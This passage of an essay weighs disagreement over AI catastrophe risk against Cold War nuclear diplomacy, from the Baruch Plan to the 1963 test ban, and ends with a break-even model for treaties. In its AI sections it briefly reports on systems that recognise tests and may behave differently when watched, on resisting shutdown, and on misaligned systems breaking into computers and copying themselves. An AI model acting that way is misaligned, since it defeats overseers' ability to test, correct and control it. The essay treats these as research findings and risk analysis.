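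Even a clear "yes" in 2030 might not resolve much of the disagreement. People may picture different events when they imagine the same answer, a point Rosenberg and colleagues credit to Alex Lawsen, who commented on their draft. Asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried forecaster may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine an incident that only technically meets the definition. If the answer turned out to be "yes", both could say they had expected it.

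The forecasts about "escalating warning shots", two AI incidents with large and rising death tolls, are a reason not to read too much into any of these numbers. The concerned participants gave a median risk of 23 per cent if the incidents didn't happen. If the incidents did happen, the median was 37 per cent when participants spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17 per cent when they spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version. The estimates may have fallen on either side of 23 per cent because disasters show that AI is dangerous but also push governments to act. The two versions differed in wording as well as time, so the comparison doesn't show which consideration people find stronger.

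### Different starting points

The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics doubted that AI's intelligence would quickly give it power over the physical world.

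The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of severe harm from AI (including a large fall in population or in human well-being) over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. Their disagreement is therefore partly about timing. I would not rely much on the similarity of these estimates, because nobody has a record of forecasting over a thousand years, and a broad list of bad outcomes makes high numbers easier to give.

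Much of the remaining dispute is about whether extinction or survival requires more conditions to be met. The sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If five things must all go wrong and each has a 50 per cent chance, the probability of extinction is about 3 per cent. The concerned group argued that survival requires many things to go right. If five safeguards must all hold and each has a 90 per cent chance, the probability that at least one fails is about 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, and both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which they probably aren't. Neither calculation is wrong, and people choose between them mostly according to what they already believe about how the world works.

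Rosenberg and colleagues trace that choice to broader expectations. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that the concerned participants had little choice but to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both points seem right to me. They leave the concerned side with the burden of proof, but they don't show that its view is mistaken.

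### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed the "tool" view most fully. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to build products on it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. In areas where mistakes can kill, safety rules slow adoption further.

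Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. They argue that a system can be very capable and still control nothing until somebody connects it to money, machines or weapons, and that people can limit, monitor and audit what they connect. In the best-known story of misalignment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the world into paperclips. They reply that a system which misread instructions so badly would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

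*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), published in *Science* by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton with 23 co-authors, sets out the opposing case. It argues that companies are racing to build systems that act on their own, while nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. A capable system with the wrong goals could win people's trust, break into computers and copy itself, and people might lose control for good. The paper calls on large AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

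*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains why permanence matters so much to this side. Societies usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, but nobody can learn from an accident that ends civilisation. This is a good reason to take precautions even if the danger is unlikely, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is.

The two sides therefore differ over whether small failures will come first and whether people will act on them. If both happen, Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual process can work. But if a system behaves well while people are watching and badly once it has power, its record on small jobs proves little. The UN panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which weakens the paperclip reply. This finding doesn't refute the argument about power, because a system that behaves differently when tested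 still needs somebody to give it access.

The panel's evidence on speed also supports both sides. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. But the effects on work vary with local institutions. Studies have found a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark.

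Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate argument against using p(doom) in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to arrive at a probability:

- Induction uses past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI.
- Deduction uses a tested theory, and no such theory covers AI, companies and governments together.
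- Subjective judgement is what remains, and nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting events that happen once or never.

They conclude that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers, because reasonable people can reject them.

The argument is a good reason not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement, but a weaker reason not to act, since a government that does nothing is also relying on the risk being small. The same objection would apply to nuclear war, whose probability nobody could measure either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that help under many different views of the future, such as better defences, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose measures that help only if the alarming view is right and do harm if it is wrong, such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies.

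Many of the policies they favour have support on the other side. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI might wipe out humanity within about a decade. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared positions with the team behind it. Without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe, both groups accepted that alignment is unsolved, that transparency and auditing are useful, and that governments should learn to track what AI companies are doing.

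### What can be measured

Researchers can run controlled experiments on some of the steps towards an AI catastrophe. The clearest example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly chose who could use language models and who could use only the internet.

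Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial used models from mid-2025 and may understate what newer ones can do.

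This is real progress, because it replaces a guess with a number and a margin of error. To turn it into the probability of a catastrophe, however, someone would have to multiply it by several others:

chance of catastrophe ≈ number of people who try × chance that each makes a working pathogen × chance that it spreads × chance that public health fails to contain it

Hong and colleagues measured how AI changes part of the second term, but nobody has good figures for the rest. Making success 1.4 times as likely matters a great deal if the original chance was one in a hundred, but hardly at all if it was one in a billion.

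The uncertainty also grows quickly over successive steps. If a plot needed five hard steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the whole plot would be about five times as likely to succeed. Using the low and high ends of the interval instead would multiply the plot's chance of success by about 0.2 and about 120, respectively.

In computer security, it is unclear whether a measured ability increases or reduces the danger. The UN panel describes a test of 1,507 tasks, each requiring an AI to reproduce a known software flaw. The best score rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Attackers can exploit the flaws such a system finds, but defenders can repair them. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser, after averaging 20 to 30 a month in 2025. How much damage follows depends on who gets the tool first and how fast they work.

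### Why there is no scaling law for harm

AI researchers do have scaling laws, and they look rather like the rules for blast. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to hundreds of language models:

prediction error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. Doubling the model's size cuts the second term by about a fifth. Companies use such formulas to plan training runs that cost many millions of dollars.

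But the formula predicts only how well a model guesses the next piece of text, not when a model will be able to write an attack program, let alone what anyone will do with it. Grey and Segerie draw a curve in which risk climbs as capability grows, but they label it illustrative, and no one has the data to draw a real one.

A nuclear blast obeys the same physics in every test, but harm from AI depends on people who adapt, including attackers, defenders, companies and governments. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Unlike a bomb's yield, its abilities can change when someone gives it new tools.

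AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how much outsiders can learn about it. Geoffrey Taylor could estimate the yield of the first atomic bomb from published photographs, but an outside researcher can't learn much about a company's most advanced AI without the company's help. The UN panel notes that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems and choose which results to share with governments. Giving independent testers full access would remove one reason experts disagree, but only about what the systems can do.

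### Bodies meant to build consensus

Governments have set up two international efforts to establish what experts agree on. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes three tasks that are useful for judging them. He thinks many people produce evidence, a few bring it together, and nobody yet forms a consensus about what it means.

The International AI Safety Report is his best example of the second. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel. The second edition, from February 2026, concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities that loss of human control would require, but were improving in relevant ways. It reported that experts disagree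 widely about how likely loss of control is, and did not try to settle the disagreement.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more formal standing. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve until February 2029 and will report every year, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Two members come from the United States, two from China and one from Russia, all serving in a personal capacity. According to CADE's *UN launches first independent scientific panel on artificial intelligence*, António Guterres told the members at their first meeting that their job was to help policymakers move from competing narratives to shared evidence.

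The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, the date that Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) gives. Its members agreed on a good deal:

- AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them.
- Nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.
- There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and evidence is accumulating of cases in which they don't.
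- The gap between abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

Scientists from rival countries have thus accepted a description of how AI could go wrong, which is the closest the field has come to agreeing on a mechanism. But the summary uses "may" without giving a probability, so a sceptic who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could sign it as easily as someone who thinks it is one in four.

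The members also acknowledge what they can't yet conclude. They write that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". The result from Hong and colleagues suggests that even the claim about expertise should be treated with caution, at least for novices in a laboratory in 2025. The panel also reaches no firm conclusion on jobs or economic growth, and finds little evidence on whether existing rules for AI work.

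Its mandate excludes military AI. This is a serious gap for a body meant to give rival governments a common set of facts, because those governments have most to fear from one another in weapons and cyber operations.

The panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel. The panel also takes one of its main ideas from the report, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is good or wait until it may be too late.

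Bommasani, writing before the panel existed, doubted that it would last, citing remarks President Trump made at the United Nations in September 2025. He wants NeurIPS to form a consensus using methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). NeurIPS could gather more AI researchers than any UN body, but it depends on AI companies for money and many of its attendees.

The IPCC's methods would help either body. IPCC authors argue until they agree or establish that they can't. They attach fixed probability ranges to words such as "likely", describe alternative interpretations and publish dissenting comments. The UN panel offers its report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, so a reader can't tell which findings all 40 accept. If the members gave a probability range for each route to disaster and recorded who disagreed and why, they would probably still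 disagree widely about the risk of extinction. But governments could at least see whether they disagree about what the machines will do or about what the people in charge of them will do.

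## Was settled science what made nuclear agreements possible?

Two negotiations suggest that settled science is not what allows rivals to agree. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed placing atomic energy under international control. Nobody doubted what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the talks failed. In 1963 the same two governments and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, while scientists were still arguing about how much harm the tests did and whether anyone could detect a secret one.

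### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would run every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and would license or inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only in the last of several stages.

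Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy every existing one within three months, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report some uncertainty in those years about the impact of atomic energy, but find that people widely expected any future major war to bring atomic attacks that would wipe out cities and kill millions. The many reasons they give for the plan's failure do not include doubt about the bomb's power.

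One reason was that the order of the stages favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to begin by revealing its nuclear resources, while the United States gave up nothing comparable and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to making a card player show his only two cards before his opponent decided whether to continue the game. Inspection was a problem at any stage, because inspectors thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both sides.

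Neither government wanted a deal very much. Many American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the technology to exploit poor uranium quickly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

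After August 1945, Stalin committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. According to the historians on whom Zaidi and Dafoe rely, he did not appear to fear the weapon's destructive effects. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

People knew how powerful the bomb was but drew opposite conclusions. Many scientists decided that it had to be under international control, while the American and Soviet governments decided that they needed it. Some American generals and journalists favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe think international control might have succeeded if policymakers had been radically more worried about an arms race, but they were not that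 worried, even though they knew what one bomb would do to a city.

This failure shows that two governments can agree about a weapon's effects and still agree about little else that a treaty requires, though a single case can't show that shared knowledge is useless in a negotiation.

### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), the bomb yielded 15 megatons, when the highest prediction had been 6. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the lithium fuel contributed far more than scientists had expected. They had counted on one form of lithium, which made up 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb, but the other form also fed the explosion.

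By the cube-root rule, an error of this size extends the reach of a given blast pressure by only 36 per cent. The fallout was much worse than planned, and the wind carried it over the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik. It also reached the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat about 145 kilometres away. All 23 men on board developed radiation sickness, according to The National Interest's *Castle Bravo*, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

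The accident caused outrage around the world and created pressure for a test ban, as the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes. Within weeks, Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to testing. American officials played down the harm. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's nuclear weapons, publicly blamed the fishermen's skin injuries on chemically active coral dust rather than radioactivity, and described the islanders as well and happy. The three nuclear powers took another nine years to agree on a treaty.

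They spent much of that time arguing about fallout's effects on people who lived thousands of kilometres from any test. The most worrying part of the worldwide fallout was strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. Cows that eat contaminated grass pass strontium-90 into their milk, and people who drink the milk store it in their bones. Strontium-90 takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity.

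### Lewis's straight line

Geneticists agreed that even very small doses of radiation cause some harmful mutations in the cells that produce sperm and eggs. They disagreed about how many, and about whether small doses also cause cancer in the people exposed. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which was also responsible for protecting the public from radiation, assumed that there was a threshold below which radiation did no harm, as there is for many poisons. The body can break down a little alcohol every day, for example, but a month's supply at once could be fatal.

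Edward Lewis, a fruit-fly geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), challenged this assumption in the journal *Science* in May 1957. Caron (2003), in *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*, describes how he compared leukaemia rates in four groups of people who had received radiation:

- survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki
- adults whom doctors had treated with X-rays for arthritis of the spine
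- infants whom doctors had treated with X-rays for an enlarged thymus gland
- American radiologists, who had received radiation at work for years.

Lewis found that leukaemia rose roughly in proportion to dose in these groups and saw no sign of a threshold. He estimated that each rad (a hundredth of a gray) caused two extra cases a year per million people. To explain this, he proposed that leukaemia begins with a mutation in a body cell. Experiments on flies had shown that mutations increase in proportion to dose, so leukaemia should do the same.

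This is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that even the smallest dose carries some risk. By Lewis's estimate, a dose of a tenth of a rad to all 170 million Americans then living would have caused about 34 extra cases of leukaemia a year. About 12,000 Americans already developed the disease each year, so nobody could have identified the extra ones.

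The argument's weakness was that the people Lewis studied had received far more radiation than fallout delivered, and he extended the line down to doses at which he had no cancer data. The Atomic Energy Commission was in no better position, since its scientists, according to Caron, could not offer any evidence for a threshold.

Lewis did not set out to stop the tests. He told Caron that it was better to state a risk than to tell people there was none, and that his estimates could reassure patients who needed radiation treatment. Others soon used his figures for a political purpose.

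### Pauling against Teller

In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries, calling for an end to nuclear tests. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, and Albert Latter, another weapons expert, replied in *Life* magazine that the risk from fallout was overrated. Pauling and Teller debated on television in San Francisco on 20 February, an event that *The Pauling-Teller Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology describes in detail.

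Pauling said that continued testing at the current rate would cause genetic disease in 15,000 children a year. Teller answered that nobody had proved any damage with decent statistics. He thought small doses might be harmful, harmless or even helpful. But his main argument was about the Soviet Union. He told viewers that its leaders could not be trusted and that only force could keep the peace for now, so the United States had to keep developing its weapons. The philosopher Sidney Hook took the same side and called the health effects part of "the tragic costs of freedom", as Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* recounts.

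The two scientists disagreed much less about the physics than viewers might have thought. In 1962 Pauling wrote *Comments on the article "The Fallout Scare"*, a reply to another of Teller's magazine articles. Teller had written that people were receiving about 0.003 roentgens a year from fallout, and Pauling accepted this as compatible with his own figures. Teller pointed out that cosmic rays alone gave the people of Denver 0.05 roentgens a year, and said that if such small doses were dangerous, the city should be evacuated. Pauling objected to the words "dangerous" and "insignificant", which he said expressed Teller's opinion. He also complained that Teller never told readers how many children the tests would affect, which would have let them judge for themselves.

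Pauling's own number shows how fragile such estimates were. He reasoned as follows:

1. Parents have about 4 million babies with serious defects each year, and gene mutations cause about half of these defects.
2. If people received twice as much radiation as they naturally do, mutations would eventually increase by 10 per cent.
3. Tests that released 10 megatons of fission energy a year would add a tenth of the natural dose, so mutations would increase by 1 per cent.
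4. The total number of babies with serious defects would therefore rise by half of 1 per cent.

Half of 1 per cent of 4 million is 20,000 a year. Pauling wrote 100,000, five times what his own assumptions imply. The correct result is close to the 15,000 he had given in the debate.

George Beadle, who headed Caltech's biology division, thought people's views on strategy were shaping their views on health. Those who believed nuclear weapons prevented war tended to dismiss the biological hazards, while those who believed the weapons made war more likely felt "an almost irresistible tendency" to support their case with arguments that only sounded scientific. If he was right, better data on fallout would not have brought the two sides much closer, because their underlying disagreement was about the Soviet Union.

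### One in 20,000, or 150,000 deaths

Both sides could describe the same dose truthfully and leave opposite impressions. Radiation experts now measure such doses in sieverts, which take account of how much harm each kind of radiation does. For gamma rays, one sievert corresponds to one gray. Suppose that nuclear tests gave each of the 3 billion people then alive one millisievert, a thousandth of a sievert, and that the risk of fatal cancer is 5 per cent per sievert, a common modern estimate.

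risk for each person = 0.001 sievert × 5% per sievert = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000

total deaths = 3 billion people × 1/20,000 = 150,000

Supporters and opponents of testing could use the same dose and the same risk to argue opposite sides. A supporter could say that the added risk to any one person was tiny and that people receive as much radiation from nature in about five months as from the tests, while an opponent could say that the tests would kill as many people as live in a fair-sized city.

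Counting deaths could not have settled the matter. If one person in five dies of cancer anyway, the tests would raise that share from 20 to 20.005 per cent. To see that difference clearly, researchers would need to compare two groups of about 500 million people each, alike except in their exposure to fallout.

In September 1957, a committee of American scientists showed in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* that pairs of seemingly conflicting conclusions followed from the same data. If testing continued, strontium-90 would eventually give people's bones about half the dose they received from natural sources, which was a two-thousandth of the smallest dose that doctors had linked to a case of bone cancer. But if harm was proportional to dose, the tests up to 1956 alone would cause leukaemia or bone cancer in 60,000 people.

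Like Beadle, the committee noticed that people who thought tests were valuable to national security were likely to call the hazard negligible, while those who wanted a ban were likely to call it alarming. It considered both words too simple. It concluded that fallout deserved "moderate weight" in the decision, but that governments should decide mainly on other grounds. In effect, the committee, which had studied the health dispute closely, was telling governments not to wait for it to be settled.

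In December 1955 the United Nations General Assembly also tried to establish the facts by creating a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, with members from 15 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Its first report, in 1958, estimated leukaemia cases both with and without a threshold, meaning a dose below which radiation causes no leukaemia, and did not choose between the two estimates. Soviet members wanted the report to call for an immediate end to nuclear testing, but the majority refused.

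Experts still disagree about the effects of very small doses of radiation. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine questioned the linear no-threshold model at low doses, while a year later the US National Academies judged that the evidence was consistent with it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to reconsider its reliance on the model. Governments signed a test ban without waiting for scientists to settle this dispute.

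### Could anyone detect a secret test?

Scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to discuss how to police a ban. This meeting, the Conference of Experts, was supposed to deal with technical questions only. The experts studied several ways of detecting an explosion:

- Pressure gauges can pick up sound waves in the air, and underwater microphones can pick them up in the sea.
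- Radio receivers can pick up the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion above ground.
- Aircraft and ground stations can collect radioactive debris. CIA's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* notes that this would work better the longer a ban lasted, because there would be less old debris in the air.
- Seismometers can record the shaking of the ground. They offer the only way to get a first indication of an underground test.

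The experts agreed that a network of about 170 control posts on land, with some ships, could police a ban. They thought it could identify most underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, although inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War had reached the kind of technical consensus that a treaty needs, according to the argument about settled science. President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing once negotiations began. From November 1958 the Americans, British and Soviets all stopped testing.

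The consensus lasted only a few months. TIME's *The Atom* reported that the 5-kiloton figure rested on a single test, Rainier, in 1957. Rainier yielded only 1.7 kilotons, and the experts had to extrapolate from it to larger explosions. Several more American underground tests in October 1958 shook the ground less than expected. American officials heard that the new data were "considerably more reliable", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The lower limit for the Geneva network rose from about 5 kilotons to about 20. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* records that British and American scientists revised their estimates together. The Soviet Union at first refused to reopen the experts' findings.

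In 1959 Latter, who had written with Teller about fallout, made the problem much worse when he proposed that a state could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a very large underground cavity, an idea known as decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. It then pushes on them too gently to crush the rock, and most of the energy stays in the cavity as heat and pressure. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 300.

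The physics of decoupling was sound, though Soviet scientists had some reason for suspicion because the idea came from a supporter of continued testing. In 1966 the United States exploded a small bomb in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a salt formation in Mississippi, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. Nobody had this measurement in 1963, when experts could still argue about how well decoupling would work and whether anyone could secretly dig a large enough cavity.

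Because seismometers could not always distinguish a small test from an earthquake, negotiators argued about how many suspicious sites inspectors could visit each year. The United States first wanted about 20 inspections and by early 1963 had come down to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three, and the Soviet government said more would amount to spying.

The number of inspections was only partly a scientific question. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 suspicious tremors in a year, ten of which are secret tests. Seven inspections at randomly chosen sites would have a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one test site, and three would have a 27 per cent chance. Seismologists could improve the estimate of how many tremors looked suspicious, but governments had to decide how great a chance of being cheated to accept and how many foreign inspectors to let in.

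### How the treaty got round both disputes

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

This removed the need for inspectors. An explosion in the air produces a flash, a pressure wave and debris that aircraft can collect outside the country's borders, so each government could watch the others with its own equipment. Space was a partial exception. CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* notes that the Geneva experts had not discussed explosions millions of kilometres from Earth. The first American satellites for detecting tests in space went into orbit only in October 1963. The three governments accepted the remaining risk, perhaps because a secret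 test in deep space would have been slow and expensive.

The treaty also did not require agreement on how many people fallout would kill. Its preamble expressed a wish to end radioactive contamination of the environment but gave no estimate of cancers or mutations. To set a safe annual limit for fallout, the negotiators would have had to decide whether small doses were harmful. They avoided this question by banning the tests that caused nearly all fallout. People who agreed with Pauling could see the treaty as a way to save lives, while those who thought the health risk negligible could support it for other reasons.

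The disagreement about cancer hardly limited what governments could agree to in the treaty, but the disagreement about detection prevented a complete ban. Richards and Zavales, in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, find that all the most important technical issues in monitoring a comprehensive ban had appeared by 1963. Governments did not adopt such a treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. In the meantime the nuclear powers kept testing underground. The United States carried out about 800 underground tests in all, most of them after 1963.

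The success was therefore modest. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, though France and China did not sign it and tested in the atmosphere afterward, China until 1980. It did little to slow the arms race. Unsettled science did not prevent an agreement in 1963, but the treaty required the parties to give up much less than Baruch's plan would have.

### Why 1963?

Eisenhower had suggested an atmospheric test ban in 1959. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty that, like the one signed in 1963, left out underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected it within days but accepted almost the same terms less than a year later. In the meantime scientists had not settled how harmful low radiation doses were, and they still could not reliably detect small underground tests, so the Soviet Union must have changed its position for some other reason.

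The most familiar explanation for the 1963 test ban is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war, and both wrote afterwards about making progress on a test ban. In a June 1963 speech, Kennedy called for a less hostile relationship with the Soviet Union and announced talks in Moscow. On 2 July, Khrushchev publicly accepted a ban that did not cover underground tests, and negotiators finished the text before the end of the month.

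The crisis only partly explains the agreement, although the timing fits. For months afterward, the two governments still disagreed about the number of inspections. Fear of war may have made both leaders want an agreement, but they reached one only after they dropped the part of the ban they could not verify. The crisis also reminded them how easily a confrontation could escalate, but they learned nothing from it about fallout or seismology.

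Public fear of fallout is another explanation. In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons. In the United States, the National Committee for a SANE Nuclear Policy had 150 local chapters, according to Arms Control Wonk, and researchers were finding strontium-90 in milk and children's teeth. Caron, who wrote her study at Lewis's university with his help, says his work made a "crucial contribution" to the debates that led to the treaty.

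Protest explains American and British policy better than Soviet policy, because Soviet citizens had no comparable freedom to organise. Khrushchev did hear the case against testing from Andrei Sakharov, one of his weapons designers. In 1958 Sakharov used the linear assumption to estimate that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm about 10,000 people. He objected when Khrushchev decided to resume testing in 1961, but Khrushchev overruled him. That October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever.

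Arms Control Wonk points to military interest instead. On this account, Khrushchev was ready to ban atmospheric tests once Soviet scientists had shown that they could improve their weapons by testing underground. The Soviet Union had also just finished two large series of atmospheric tests. American officials reasoned similarly. In 1958 Eisenhower's science advisers concluded that a halt to testing would preserve the American technical lead for at least several years, and in 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for a ban conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests.

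In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement in Europe. The Soviet Union badly wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and a test ban that West Germany signed would help. Both superpowers also hoped to make it harder for China to build a bomb, but China tested one in October 1964.

These explanations are compatible, and none requires scientists to have agreed on how many people fallout would kill. Military interest is probably the best explanation for why the treaty allowed underground tests, since both countries' armed forces wanted to continue them and neither government had to accept inspectors. The Cuban crisis and Soviet concerns about Germany and China better explain why Khrushchev accepted in 1963 what he had refused in 1962.

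Science still mattered in a more limited way. Without measurements of strontium-90 in milk and bones, people far from the test sites would have had no reason to think that the tests affected them. Even Teller accepted the measured doses and conceded that some damage was possible. The governments that signed in 1963 believed that fallout reached everyone and might do harm, and they did not need to know whether it would kill a few people or hundreds of thousands.

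## Can states agree on a danger whose size is disputed?

Governments can sign the same treaty with very different beliefs about the danger, as the signatories of the Partial Test Ban Treaty did. Each government only has to believe that the treaty's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A simple model shows when disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe makes a treaty harder to reach.

### The break-even probability

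Suppose a treaty would remove part of a risk. A government gains by signing if:

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of the treaty

Two governments might disagree only about how likely a catastrophe is. If both think it would do each of them 100 units of harm and that a treaty would halve the risk, the treaty is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit to a government that puts the probability at 2 per cent. It is worth 10 units to one that puts the probability at 20 per cent.

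The break-even probability is the estimate at which a government neither gains nor loses by signing:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

| Cost to each government | Break-even probability | Government that estimates 2% | Government that estimates 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | Gains 0.5 and signs | Gains 9.5 and signs |
| 5 | 10% | Would lose 4 and refuses | Gains 5 and signs |
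| 12 | 24% | Would lose 11 and refuses | Would lose 2 and refuses |

Disagreement about how probable the danger is blocks a treaty only when one government's estimate is high enough to justify the treaty's burdens and the other's is not. If even the lower estimate justifies them, both governments sign without settling their argument. If even the higher estimate does not, neither signs, and they would still refuse if one persuaded the other.

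How much governments would disagree about a treaty depends greatly on whose forecasts of AI catastrophe they believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median forecast was 5 per cent among experts and 2.4 per cent among superforecasters. Assuming the same loss and share of risk removed, a government that believed the experts and one that believed the superforecasters would disagree only about treaties costing between 1.2 and 2.5 units. The two sides in the institute's eight-week debate ended at 20 and 0.12 per cent. Two governments that held those views would disagree about every treaty costing between 0.06 and 10 units.

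Doubts about the treaty have the same effect as doubts about the danger. A government that puts the probability at 20 per cent but expects the treaty to remove only a twentieth of the risk values the treaty at 1 unit, just as the sceptical government does.

A payment can sometimes make an agreement possible. When the treaty costs 5 units, the worried government gains 5 and the sceptical one loses 4. If the worried government pays the other between 4 and 5 units, both are better off.

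### Racing, distrust and exaggerated doubt

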